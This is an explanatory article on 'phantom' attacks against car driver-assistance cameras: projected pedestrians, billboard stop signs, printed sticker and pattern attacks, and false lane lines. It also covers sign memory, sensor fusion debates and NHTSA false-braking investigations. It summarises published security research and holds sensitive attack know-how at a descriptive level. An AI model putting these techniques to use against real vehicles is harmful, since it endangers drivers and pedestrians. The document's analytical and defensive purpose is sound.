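Carmakers have good reasons to build in such a memory. A new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards, and the cars that read speed limits displayed the new one only as they passed the sign. A stop sign still applies if a lorry blocks the camera's view before the car reaches it.

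The evidence for stop signs is weaker than "three of four" suggests, because only two of the models could read stop signs, and one of those was the model that did not retain signs. The team does not name the four models, under an agreement with the manufacturers, and says only that they come from a list of five that includes the 2023 Tesla Model 3. The study therefore does not show whether a Tesla retains signs, although such a memory would explain why the Model X kept braking in the billboard test. The shortest sign in the memory test lasted one second, so it is unknown whether these cars would store a sign that lasted half a second.

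### What memory does to an attack's chances

The car keeps a sign in memory after detecting it once, which makes appearing attacks easier and hiding attacks harder. An attacker showing a false sign needs the car to detect it at only one moment during the approach, but an attacker hiding a real sign has to prevent detection throughout the approach.

Call the attack's chance of success at a given moment p. If the moments are independent, and there are m of them, the chances for the whole approach are

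appearing attack: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

hiding attack: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

An attack that succeeds only 20% of the time at any one moment gives these results:

| Moments | False sign appears | Real sign stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 89% | about one in ten million |

Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning in a form that suits road measurements. They divide the distance d from which a detector can normally see the sign into n stretches, and measure the attack's average success per camera image in each stretch, fᵢ. With the car's speed v, and the shortest time t in which the car can store a sign, their two measures are

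SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/nvt)

SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/nvt)

where AA stands for appearing attack and HA for hiding attack. The car takes d/v seconds to cover the distance, so there are d/(vt) moments in which it could store the sign, and the exponent shares them out among the n stretches. If the success rate is the same everywhere, the measures reduce to 1 − (1 − f)^m and f^m, which are the formulas behind the table.

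The paper plots results for two to five moments, so the last row of the table, for ten moments, goes beyond its range. At 25 mph, a car covers 30 m in about 2.7 seconds, which is long enough for ten moments if the car can store a sign in 0.27 seconds, but for fewer than three if storing takes a full second. Since t is known only to be one second or less for these cars, the exact percentages mean little.

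The ranking of the two kinds of attack is more reliable than the percentages. Wang and colleagues prove that, at equal success rates, the appearing attack always does at least as well. This holds even if the moments are not independent, because an attack that succeeds at every moment has also succeeded at one. The size of the gap does depend on independence, and real moments are not independent because the same detector processes the same picture in the same light again and again. If the detector responded identically at every moment, both attacks would succeed 20% of the time, however long the approach. Actual cars should fall between this case and the figures in the table.

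The measures also use the success rate for single camera images as the chance that the car stores the sign. If the car stores a sign only after several detections in a row, this overstates an appearing attack's chances. It also misjudges a hiding attack, which then needs only to break up the run. A split-second phantom can be detected only while it is visible, so a 500 ms phantom has just half a second of the 2.7-second approach in which to satisfy the car's confirmation rule. Once it does, the car's memory keeps the sign in force.

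When Wang and colleagues applied their measures to earlier attacks, the hiding and appearing versions of one attack, SIB, switched rank. In single-image tests on the detector SIB was designed for, the hiding version looked about three times as effective as the appearing version. With memory included, the hiding version's calculated success rate fell from 87% to 45%, while the appearing version's reached 88%. Against detectors SIB was not designed for, the rates were 12% for hiding and 64% for appearing. These results are estimates of what a car would do, because they combine outdoor measurements of printed patterns with a model of memory.

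### Tests on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues also tested hiding attacks on the four cars. They reproduced three published attacks, each in two versions designed against two detectors, and applied them as printed stickers to stop signs and 25 mph signs. Counting only the signs each car could read, there were 30 combinations, and the team drove each one three times. The cars read all the unaltered signs correctly. The attack never worked in 28 of the combinations and worked on all three drives in the other two. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign detection. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against detectors their attacks were not designed for.

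These tests don't show that commercial cars resist visual attacks in general, phantoms included, because every test was an attempt to make a car miss a real sign. The memory that may have defeated these hiding attacks would help a phantom attack.

Memory probably doesn't fully explain why the attacks failed. The car that did not retain signs in memory resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the only car that any attack fooled did have a memory. The low test speed also gave the cars more chances to detect the sign. The team drove at 5 mph, the limit on the car-park roof it used, so a car starting about 50 m away took more than 20 seconds to reach the sign. At 30 mph it would have taken less than four.

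Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested the opposite case on cars from two leading brands. They used printed patterns that look like logos or street art but that a detector classifies as a sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" warning. They drove each car past the pattern ten times in each arrangement, with the pattern straight ahead or off to the side, and moved the car away after every run to clear its memory. The car displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

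The contrast between 97% and 6.67% is what we would expect from the memory formulas. But the two studies used different attacks and partly different signs, and they shared two researchers, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The patterns were also in view for the whole approach, so the result is evidence about printed phantoms, not brief ones. A symbol on the dashboard is also a smaller effect than an unwanted stop.

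Ma and colleagues used simulation to test whether a car would stop. The simulated car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs, but never for the patterns from earlier attacks. They attribute the difference mainly to range, because the car recognised the older patterns only when it was too close for them to affect its driving. The memory formulas treat every moment alike, but a car that first detects a false sign while drawing level with it may never stop.

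### The cost of waiting longer

A carmaker could block the briefest phantoms by requiring an object to stay visible longer before the system reacts to it. Cars already have some such threshold, which Moiseev says is meant to avoid false detections from, for example, dirt on the camera lens. The Tesla's threshold was more than three times as long as the Mobileye's, so a 125 ms sign that reliably fooled the Mobileye would usually, perhaps always, have failed to fool the Tesla.

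However, the attacker can respond by showing the phantom for longer. An advertisement lasts several seconds, and keeping a stop sign up for one second instead of half a second only increases the risk that someone notices. The extra delay also makes the car respond later to every real hazard, and a car at 60 km/h covers almost 7 m in 400 ms. A strict rule may also reject real objects. If a detector recognises a real sign in 90% of images, the chance that it does so in eight particular images in a row is only 43%, so the car may have to wait for a later run of eight.

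The right threshold probably depends on the object. A stop sign is normally in view for several seconds, so a car can usually watch it for one second before deciding. A child who runs out from between parked cars may not leave time for that. The 416 ms result came from stop signs and is little evidence of how quickly the same car treats a pedestrian as real, although WIRED reports that the group also made a Tesla stop for a phantom pedestrian that appeared for a fraction of a second.

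A longer threshold for signs alone would therefore have only minor drawbacks, but it would do little to stop the more dangerous phantoms. It would also do nothing against a sign printed on the back of a bus, which stays in view for as long as the car follows the bus.

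## Why a car brakes on the camera's word alone

The Tesla Model X that braked for a projected pedestrian had a forward-facing radar and twelve ultrasonic sensors as well as its cameras. A projection has no depth, so the radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected a person on the road. Nassi and colleagues' 2021 demonstration paper describes this as a disagreement between the camera and the depth sensors, which the Model X resolves by treating the phantom as real.

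The radar matters most here because the ultrasonic sensors reach only about 8 m. A car at 18 mph covers that distance in one second, so for most of the approach the ultrasonic sensors could not have detected a real pedestrian either.

The billboard test, which the demonstration paper uses to make its point, is weaker evidence than the projected pedestrian. The television stood in the road, where the radar may well have detected it as a solid object, and radar cannot read a stop sign, real or fake. The camera and radar may therefore not have disagreed.

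On their project page, Nassi and colleagues say they believe the car's behaviour is "probably" the result of a "better safe than sorry" policy. They inferred this from what the car did. But the car would brake the same way whether its software checked the radar data and overrode it or never compared the two sensors for pedestrians.

### Replies from Tesla and Mobileye

Neither company's reply settles the question. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* reports that between May and October 2019 the researchers wrote to both companies through their bug bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting security flaws. By the researchers' account, Mobileye answered that there was no flaw because its system had recognised a picture of a road sign, which was "good enough" for the device to accept. That reply states a clear policy, but it concerns a device that can only inform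 the driver.

Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign recogniser by changing the car's internal configuration. The researchers replied that this change did not affect how the car braked for the pedestrian, and they left the stop-sign demonstration out of that version of their paper. Their reply seems fair, since recognising signs and recognising people are separate tasks.

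In October 2020, after the tests on newer hardware, Tesla wrote to the researchers again. According to the WIRED report that Ben-Gurion University reprinted, the company said Autopilot was only for a "fully attentive driver" who is ready to take over. Mirsky answered that people do not use it that way, but neither argument explains why the car relied on its camera.

In a September 2016 blog post, reproduced in full in Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology*, Tesla said it planned to let radar trigger braking even when the camera detected nothing. Until then, the radar had only supplemented the camera. Andrew Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* recounts a crash four months earlier that killed the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot. The car hit the side of a white lorry that its vision system had failed to detect against a bright sky.

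Tesla therefore had reason to worry about requiring two sensors to agree, and it chose to let the car act on one sensor alone. The post describes older hardware and a case where the radar detects something and the camera doesn't, which is the reverse of a phantom attack. Even so, the post makes the researchers' inference more plausible.

### The cost of a missed hazard

The policy has a simple justification. Let p be the probability that a detected obstacle is real. Braking is the better choice when

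p × cost of a missed hazard > (1 − p) × cost of false braking

The car should brake when the average loss from driving on is greater than the average loss from braking. If the loss from a missed hazard is 99 times the loss from false braking, the two averages are equal when the hazard has a 1% chance of being real, because 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 × 1. The car should then brake for anything that has more than a 1% chance of being real. If the loss from a missed hazard is only nine times as large, the threshold is 10%.

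The figure of 99 is an illustration, and the right ratio depends on the situation. False braking is more dangerous when a lorry is close behind, and failing to detect a pedestrian is far worse than failing to detect a cardboard box.

The ratio also depends on the driver. If an attentive driver would brake in time for 99 of every 100 hazards the system misses, the average harm from a miss falls from 99 to about 1, and the threshold rises to about 50%. Tesla's reply about attentive drivers therefore supports requiring more evidence before braking, while Mirsky's answer that drivers don't pay attention supports requiring less, which leaves the car more exposed to phantoms. The driver makes less difference for emergency braking, which intervenes mainly when the driver has not reacted.

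### How little a missing radar echo proves

Tesla's description of radar suggests that it is of limited help against phantoms, because its failure to detect a pedestrian is not strong evidence that nobody is there. In a 2016 post reproduced by Electrek, Tesla wrote that people appear "partially translucent" to radar and that painted plastic or wood is almost as transparent to it as glass.

Suppose that, based on the camera alone, a detected pedestrian has a 95% chance of being real. Suppose also that the radar misses 30% of real pedestrians and detects nothing 95% of the time when no pedestrian is there.

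Out of 1,000 such camera detections, 950 are of real people, and the radar misses 285 of those. The other 50 are false, and the radar detects nothing in 47.5 of them on average. That makes 332.5 detections without a radar echo, of which 285 are of real people. The missing echo lowers the probability that the person is real from 95% to about 86%, so the car should still brake.

The same calculation is shorter in odds:

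new odds = old odds × (chance of no echo from a real pedestrian / chance of no echo without one)

A probability of 95% is odds of 19 to 1. If the radar detects nothing, the odds fall to 19 × 0.30 / 0.95 = 6 to 1. For the probability to fall below 1%, the odds would have to fall below 1 to 99, which would require a radar that misses no more than about 1 in 2,000 pedestrians.

With a 30% miss rate, the radar hardly ever changes the decision, because it matters only when the camera's own probability is between 1% and about 3%. Below that range the car would not brake anyway, and above it a missing echo doesn't lower the probability enough to prevent braking.

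Repeated measurements could help. The radar in Tesla's 2016 post took a snapshot every tenth of a second. If the snapshots were independent, seven in a row without an echo would lower the probability from 95% to below 1% in only 0.7 seconds. But a person who reflects radar weakly in one snapshot because of their clothing and posture will probably do so in the next. If the errors repeated exactly, seven snapshots would provide no more evidence than one. Real radar must fall somewhere between these extremes, and a carmaker would have to measure how often the errors repeat.

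A car that refused to brake without radar confirmation would ignore almost all projected pedestrians. By these numbers, it would also ignore 30% of the real people its camera had correctly detected. According to Ben-Gurion University's reprint, Nassi told WIRED that a car designed to disregard unconfirmed objects "will probably have some accidents". He added that reducing the risk from phantoms "comes with a price".

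Charlie Miller, then lead security architect at the driverless-car company Cruise, disagreed in the same report. He argued that the problem was already solved in cars with lidar, because lidar measures distance and does not respond to pictures. In the calculation, this amounts to claiming that lidar misses very few pedestrians. That is plausible at short range in clear weather, where a missing lidar echo would be a good reason to keep driving. It would be a weaker reason in heavy rain or fog. The Ben-Gurion group did not test any car with lidar, so its experiments did not test his claim.

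### Errors that someone chooses

The 95% in the example is the share of earlier, similar-looking detections that turned out to be real. That is a sound basis for a decision as long as errors arise by accident, from shadows, reflections or dirt on the lens. These errors are scattered over many places and times, and most of the braking they cause does no harm.

An attacker picks a phantom image that the camera will score as highly as a real person, but the experience behind that score no longer applies. The car can't correct for this by allowing for the average rate of phantoms. If one pedestrian detection in 10,000 were a phantom, the 95% probability that a detection is real would barely change, and the car should still brake. Beside a hacked billboard that shows a false pedestrian to every passing car, the true probability is close to zero, but a car arriving there for the first time has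 no data to show that.

The attacker also chooses the place, which affects how much harm false braking does. Suppose that this harm is 1 on average but 50 on a fast road in dense traffic. If the harm from failing to brake for a pedestrian is still 99, the threshold for braking rises from 1% to 50/149, or about 34%. The car estimated an 86% chance that the pedestrian was real even after the radar detected no echo, so it would brake even if its software took the traffic into account.

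This is why a rule that works well on average can still be a weakness. A carmaker that tests the rule on ordinary driving will correctly find that it prevents far more harm than it causes.

### Objects that only a camera can read

A second sensor can confirm some objects much better than others. Metal reflects radar well, so radar should detect most cars. If it missed only 1% of them, a missing echo would lower the probability of a real car from 95% to about 17%. That is still above the 1% threshold for braking, but low enough to justify a gentler response.

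In practice, radar may be less reliable for detecting a stopped car. Tesla explained in its 2016 post that, to radar, bridges and overhead signs can look like obstacles on a collision course, and a soda can with its hollow end facing the car can look large and dangerous. Software that learns to discount such echoes from stationary objects may also discount the echo from a car stopped in the lane.

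Only a camera can read the face of a sign, the colour of a traffic light or, in most cars, the lane markings. Radar gives no useful evidence about these. It detects nothing whether lane lines are painted or projected, so the fraction in the odds formula is 1 and the odds remain 19 to 1. Threatpost reports that the Ben-Gurion researchers projected false lane lines that made the Model X drift towards the oncoming lane.

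The same limit applies to part of Charlie Miller's argument. He pointed out that someone can change the picture on a billboard and "lidar doesn't care". Lidar helps when the picture shows a pedestrian, because it detects a flat panel where the camera detects a person, but it doesn't help when the picture shows a stop sign, because a real stop sign is also a flat panel.

A carmaker could reasonably require more evidence before the car brakes for a sign than for a person, since driving past a stop sign on an empty road usually does no harm. The extra evidence would have to come from the camera or from a source outside the car, such as a map.

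### The price of waiting

Instead of braking at once, a car could wait for more measurements. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a delay of 200 milliseconds costs 4 m. The braking distance at that speed, with a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, is

speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 400 / 14 ≈ 29 m

The delay adds 14% to the braking distance. In an article on the phantom research, the security company Kaspersky treats a few extra feet as no great problem for developers, because braking distances are dozens of feet long.

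That is true only if there is room to spare. If a pedestrian is exactly one braking distance ahead, a car that brakes at once stops just in time, but one that waits 200 ms is still moving at 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h) when it reaches the pedestrian. Waiting 0.7 seconds for seven radar snapshots would raise the impact speed to 50 km/h. The effect is so large because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

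If the pedestrian is 60 m away, the car can watch for about a second and a half and still stop. A sensible rule would therefore require more evidence before braking for distant objects than for near ones. This rule would not help against a phantom that first appears close to the car, because there is no time to watch it.

### Graded responses

Instead of braking fully at once for a possible hazard, a car can warn the driver, ease off the accelerator or brake lightly while it gathers more evidence. The table shows what each response achieves in the first 200 ms at 20 metres per second. It assumes that the car then brakes fully if the hazard is real and takes no further action if it is false.

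| First response | Deceleration (assumed) | Stopping distance if real | Speed lost if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn only | 0 m/s² | 32.6 m | 0 km/h |
| Ease off | 1 m/s² | 32.0 m | 0.7 km/h |
| Brake lightly | 3 m/s² | 30.8 m | 2.2 km/h |
| Brake fully | 7 m/s² | 28.6 m | 5.0 km/h |

Waiting would add 4 m to the stopping distance, but braking lightly in the meantime recovers nearly half of that. If the object turns out to be a phantom, the car has lost about 2 km/h, which the driver behind may not notice. A warning is even less disruptive, but it shortens the stopping distance only if the driver reacts to it, and few drivers react within 200 ms.

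Tesla's 2016 post describes a scheme of this kind for radar. Braking starts gently and grows stronger as the system's confidence rises, reaching full force when the system is "approximately 99.99% certain of a collision". Under the simple rule that weighs the harm of each error, that threshold would imply that a false emergency stop is 9,999 times as bad as a missed hazard, which is hard to believe. More likely, Tesla expected the driver to deal with most hazards, or the software's confidence score was not a true probability.

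The Model X slowed from 18 to 14 mph for the projected pedestrian, which would fit a graded response. The test does not show why the car did not slow further.

Braking lightly at first makes a phantom less harmful, but it only postpones the decision. If the phantom stays in view and the radar still detects nothing, the car may have no better evidence after a second of light braking than it had at the start. By then the object is close, and the car has to brake fully or drive on.

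### Changes in the cars' sensors

Many Teslas no longer have a radar to check the camera against. Tesla removed it from the Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022. In October 2022 the company announced that it would drop the ultrasonic sensors too. According to Electrek (2022), Tesla's reasoning is that people drive by sight on roads designed for people, so a car should do the same with cameras and neural networks, without radar data to "pollute" the system. Until May 2022, Tesla limited automatic steering to 75 mph on the cars without radar.

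The disagreement that the Ben-Gurion group described therefore cannot arise in a car with cameras alone, but the phantom can.

Tesla may have partly returned to radar. Andrew Miller reports that in late 2023 it introduced a high-resolution radar with its newer Hardware 4 computer and fed the data into the driving network. That is hard to reconcile with Elon Musk's statement in August 2025 that Tesla had turned its radars off. Some Model S and Model X cars have such a radar, but it is unclear how much the driving software uses it.

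Most other companies fit several kinds of sensor (Weißenberg, 2026, *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*). Each of Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxis has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*. General Motors plans to combine cameras, radar and lidar in a 2028 system that will let drivers stop watching the road in some conditions. Teslarati quotes Uber's chief executive as saying that all of Uber's partners use the same three types of sensor.

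These are mostly driverless cars or plans for them, and ordinary driver assistance is simpler. Mobileye supplies dozens of carmakers, and Andrew Miller describes its basic systems as relying on cameras and basic radar. If that is typical, the second sensor in an ordinary car is still usually radar, the sensor whose failure to detect a pedestrian is the weakest evidence that no pedestrian is there.

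Mobileye's robotaxis run two subsystems in parallel, one with cameras and one with lidar and radar, and each is meant to drive safely alone. The car is less likely to miss a hazard if either subsystem can stop it, but then a phantom that deceives the camera subsystem can stop it too.

### The dispute over cameras alone

Musk's main objection to extra sensors is a problem he calls sensor contention. In an August 2025 post quoted in Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025), he asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He says this ambiguity makes driving more dangerous and that Tesla removed its radars to improve safety.

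The argument for removing radar has some merit. Suppose a car's camera causes one false braking event in 10,000 km and its radar causes ten. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car brakes falsely about 11 times in that distance, and removing the radar reduces this to one. Electrek's article, which is openly hostile to Musk, concedes that badly combined sensor data adds noise.

Removing the radar also makes the car miss more hazards. If the camera misses 2% of hazards and the radar 30%, and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.6%. Without the radar, the car misses 2%, more than three times as many. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the actual error rates and on how harmful a missed hazard is compared with a false alarm. Musk's question about which sensor wins involves neither.

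Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Electrek, replies to Musk that a car can combine its sensors without choosing one over the others. Every sensor has a margin of error, and a good combination gives a better estimate than any one of them. This is a good answer when the sensors measure a quantity. If the camera puts a car at 40 m and the radar puts it at 44 m, the best estimate is probably somewhere in between. The answer is less complete for phantoms, because a pedestrian is either there or not, and the car can't act on an average of conflicting readings. Software can combine the evidence into a probability, but it still needs a threshold for braking.

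Musk conceded part of the case in May 2021, when he wrote to Electrek's editor that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but he claimed that no such radar existed. The editor pointed him to some and got no reply. His objection, at least then, was to the quality of Tesla's radar, and it holds for pedestrians. A radar that misses 30% of real pedestrians gives little protection against phantom ones, so Tesla lost little of that protection by removing it.

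Tesla's other argument for cameras is that signs and traffic lights are all designed for human vision, as Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, pointed out at a company event in 2019. They are, but that doesn't make vision the best way to tell whether a person is standing in the road. Andrew Miller adds that human drivers also use hearing and balance, and that they are not a high standard, since about 1.19 million people die on the world's roads each year.

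Tesla used to have a large cost advantage. Andrew Miller estimates that in 2019 the sensors and computers on a Waymo vehicle may have cost more than $100,000, compared with perhaps $2,000 for Tesla's cameras and computer. Cheaper cars also meant that more of them were on the road collecting training data. The gap has narrowed as the price of one maker's lidar units fell from $75,000 or more in 2007 to around $500 at production volumes by 2020.

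Several critics of the camera-only approach work for Tesla's competitors. Sterling Anderson, who once ran Tesla's Autopilot programme and is now chief product officer at General Motors, called the approach almost dogmatic in an October 2026 interview, according to Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk*. He argued that radar measures relative speed directly and keeps working in fog, dust and glare. Waymo engineering executive Srikanth Thirumalai considers lidar and radar important to safety "under all conditions", according to Mathews (2025), *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*. TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems* reports a stronger claim from the company's chief executive. All three have a commercial interest in the question, as Musk does, but Anderson's point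 about speed and fog is basic physics.

The crash record is harder to interpret than either side suggests. Andrew Miller cites fatal crashes in 2016 and 2019 as evidence of the limits of vision. Both cars were built when Tesla still fitted radar, so the crashes are better evidence of how the software used its sensors than of how cars perform without radar. He also reports that Tesla's robotaxi trial in Austin had three crashes in roughly its first 7,000 miles, a far worse rate than Waymo's. Three crashes are too few for a reliable rate, and the two services differ in much more than their sensors.

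Darkness is a clearer problem for cameras, which depend on light. DonanımHaber reports that in October 2026 Musk acknowledged that detecting objects in low light was one of the main obstacles to longer night hours for Tesla's robotaxis. The Austin service was closing at 11 pm. Large projected phantoms also work mainly at night, so a car with only cameras has to classify them when those cameras have the least light.

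## False braking on the road and the rules for emergency braking

Most evidence about false braking on public roads comes from drivers' complaints. In the United States, drivers can complain to NHTSA, whose defects office opens a preliminary evaluation when it sees a pattern. The office may upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, which Newsday describes as the last step before the agency can seek a recall.

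### Tesla's cruise control

The investigation with the most reports concerns the 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y. NHTSA opened it in February 2022 after receiving 354 complaints in nine months, according to Reuters' *U.S. investigates 416,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking reports* (2022), though the agency now gives the figure as 314. NHTSA identified no crashes and closed the investigation in June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars, and NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and about 25,900 reports in total after removing duplicates.

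Typically, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers described sunny conditions with shadows on the road, and most overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. The decelerations ranged from mild braking (10 mph over three seconds, or 1.5 metres per second squared) to about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road (20 mph in one second, or 8.9 metres per second squared).

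Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low. A calculation shows why such events may not cause a crash. Suppose two cars are travelling 15 m apart at 30 metres per second (67 mph), and the one in front loses 15 mph over two seconds. If the driver behind does nothing, the cars touch after about 3.2 seconds, which gives most drivers time to react. If the front car instead braked at 8 metres per second squared and kept braking, they would touch after 1.9 seconds, and the driver behind would also have to brake very hard.

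NHTSA separates these events from AEB because they happened only while cruise control, Autopilot or Tesla's Full Self-Driving software was engaged. That makes them the closest counterpart on public roads to the Ben-Gurion tests, in which the Model X was also using cruise control or Autopilot.

The case also bears on Musk's claim that removing radar made the cars safer. According to NHTSA, some of Tesla's data matched the mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, and complaints started to climb that November. Removing radar eliminated its false alarms, but the cameras apparently produced many of their own. This is only modest evidence in favour of radar, because Tesla's camera software was new. Tesla released two updates in early 2022 to reduce unexpected braking, and incident reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

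Some of the later decline in complaints may reflect fading publicity rather than the updates, since complaints had risen around a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage. NHTSA adds that closing the investigation is not a finding that no defect exists.

### Emergency braking in other vehicles

False activations of AEB itself have had worse consequences. The largest investigation covers nearly three million Honda CR-Vs and Accords. When NHTSA upgraded it in April 2024, the agency had 1,294 consumer complaints. Across all its sources, it had reports of 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries.

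NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers a second Honda case, involving the Insight and the Passport. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) covers the 2018 and 2019 Volkswagen Atlas, a case NHTSA later narrowed to the 2019 model. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers Daimler heavy trucks.

| Vehicles | Number | Reports | Reports per 100,000 vehicles | Crashes | Latest known step |
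|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 3,727 | 0 | Closed, June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | nearly 3 million | 1,294 (consumer complaints only) | about 43 | 47 | Engineering analysis, April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 161 | 3 | Engineering analysis, January 2025 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2019 | 101,066 | 187 | 185 | 1 | Engineering analysis, December 2024 |
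| Daimler trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 139 | 24 | Engineering analysis, October 2025 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 89 | 4 | Recall, May 2026 |

*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), on the consumer site CarComplaints, lists the Volkswagen case as pending, with no recall yet. None of the ten newest investigations NHTSA listed in November 2026 concerned false braking.

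Honda and Volkswagen both told NHTSA that some customers may not have adequately understood the system and its limits. Many of those customers complained that dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. According to the AI Incident Database, Volkswagen also settled a class action over its Front Assist system while denying any defect.

Hyundai's recall is a borderline case of false braking because the fault was largely in the timing. Hyundai said it had "conservatively tuned" the camera software to detect impending crashes, according to *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026), and the cars could brake earlier than drivers expected. FOX Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026) reports that vehicles following closely behind hit four of the cars, allegedly causing four injuries. The new software changes the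 activation timing and the distance to the vehicle ahead, according to TFLcar's *Hyundai Recalls More than 421,000 Tuscon, Santa Cruz Vehicles for Unintended Braking* (2026). In effect, Hyundai now requires stronger evidence of danger before its cars brake.

About 7% of the Daimler reports involve a crash, compared with about 1% or less for the Volkswagen, the Hyundais and the smaller Honda case. Unexpected braking may be more dangerous in a heavy truck, or truck operators may be less likely to report events that do no damage. One Daimler report involved a death. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by five miles per hour.

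Daimler had offered four braking systems on these trucks. Three were versions of Detroit Assurance and had similar failure rates. The fourth, Wabco OnGuard, had a significantly lower claim rate on the same models and model years. This comparison is better evidence than one between makes, because the trucks probably did similar work on similar roads. It suggests that false braking depends heavily on design. However, NHTSA gives no figures for missed hazards, and a system that seldom brakes falsely may also be slower to brake for real obstacles.

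The 2019 investigation of more than 550,000 Nissan Rogues began with reports of 14 crashes and five injuries, and Nissan offered owners a free software update, according to Claims Journal (2019). NHTSA received more than 20 reports about the Fisker Ocean but closed the case because the maker had gone bankrupt and its answers were incomplete, according to The BRAKE Report.

### Why complaint counts are not rates

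To turn reports into a rate of false braking, an investigator needs to know how far the cars have travelled and what share of events their drivers report:

events per mile = reports / (share of events reported × miles driven)

If each of the 695,000 Teslas covered 10,000 miles a year for four years, they travelled about 28 billion miles in total, and drivers filed roughly one report per 1.1 million miles. If drivers reported one event in 100, the cars braked falsely about once every 11,000 miles, or roughly once a year for each car. If they reported one in 1,000, each car braked falsely nearly once a month. NHTSA's figures are consistent with all of these rates.

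Even the number of affected cars is uncertain. The Tesla summary includes a separate count of 3,547 unique vehicle numbers, which suggests that many reports came from the same cars, but NHTSA does not explain which reports this count covers.

Comparing similar cars removes some of the uncertainty. NHTSA found that the 2019 Atlas had the highest rate of reports among comparable Volkswagens, while the 2018 model had a rate similar to the others. Subtracting the 2019 figures from the combined ones gives about 139 reports per 100,000 cars for the 2018 model, compared with 185 for the 2019 model. The older cars had been on the road longer and should have had more reports, so the difference is probably meaningful, though it doesn't show the cause.

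### Shadows, bridges and steel plates

Drivers and investigators have named several ordinary triggers for false braking, which mislead different sensors. Infostart, a Hungarian news site, lists shadows on the road and the edges of tunnel and overpass entrances. OKDIARIO's *Lo llaman el ‘frenazo fantasma’ y es bastante peligroso* adds reflections, branches and the sudden change of light under a bridge. The sensors in this table are inferred from how each one works, because neither outlet links triggers to particular sensors.

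| Trigger | Sensor most likely to be misled | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow on the road | Camera | A dark patch has edges like an object's but no height |
| Reflection or sudden change of light | Camera | Brightness changes although the road is clear |
| Tunnel mouth | Camera, radar or both | A dark opening, surrounded by a large structure that returns echoes |
| Overpass or overhead sign | Radar, and the camera through its shadow | The radar may not measure height well enough |
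| Steel plate in the road | Radar | Metal returns a strong echo although the car can drive over it |

Shadows are the closest natural equivalent of a projected phantom, since both are patterns of light and dark on a flat road.

A radar that cannot measure small vertical angles could mistake an overpass for a stopped vehicle. At 100 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 55 m to stop. At that distance, the underside of a bridge 4.5 m above the car's radar is less than five degrees above the radar's horizontal. Trucking Dive reports that some Freightliner drivers complained that their trucks braked near bridges and overhead signs.

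NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2023) describes a test in which the agency reproduced one false activation. A Freightliner Cascadia braked hard when it detected a steel trench plate, the kind that covers a hole during roadworks. Daimler replied that the plate was not representative of real-world driving.

A wrong radar setting can also cause false braking. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a 2026 recall of more than 6,000 Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks whose software reverted to the wrong mounting position for the radar. The trucks could then brake for a stationary or slow-moving object in the left lane. A camera might have shown that the truck's own lane was clear. It would therefore be useful for the camera and radar to check each other, and a carmaker might find this easier to justify for these everyday errors than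 for rare attacks.

### Flashing lights and missed vehicles

Emergency lights can cause the opposite error, a missed detection. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) found such errors in *PaniCar*, where they investigated why Teslas with Autopilot engaged had hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented incidents.

In one experiment, the team recorded a Honda Civic with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. Red and blue emergency lights flashed on the Honda during the second half of the 30-second video. The team then ran four open-source object detectors on every frame. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and for three of the detectors they sometimes fell below 0.4. The effect occurred mainly in the dark, and adding an object tracker did not remove it.

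Feldman and colleagues could not test Tesla's own detector, and they caution that their explanation for the crashes may be wrong. They also note that driver distraction has been identified as a primary cause. NHTSA told them it was aware of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights.

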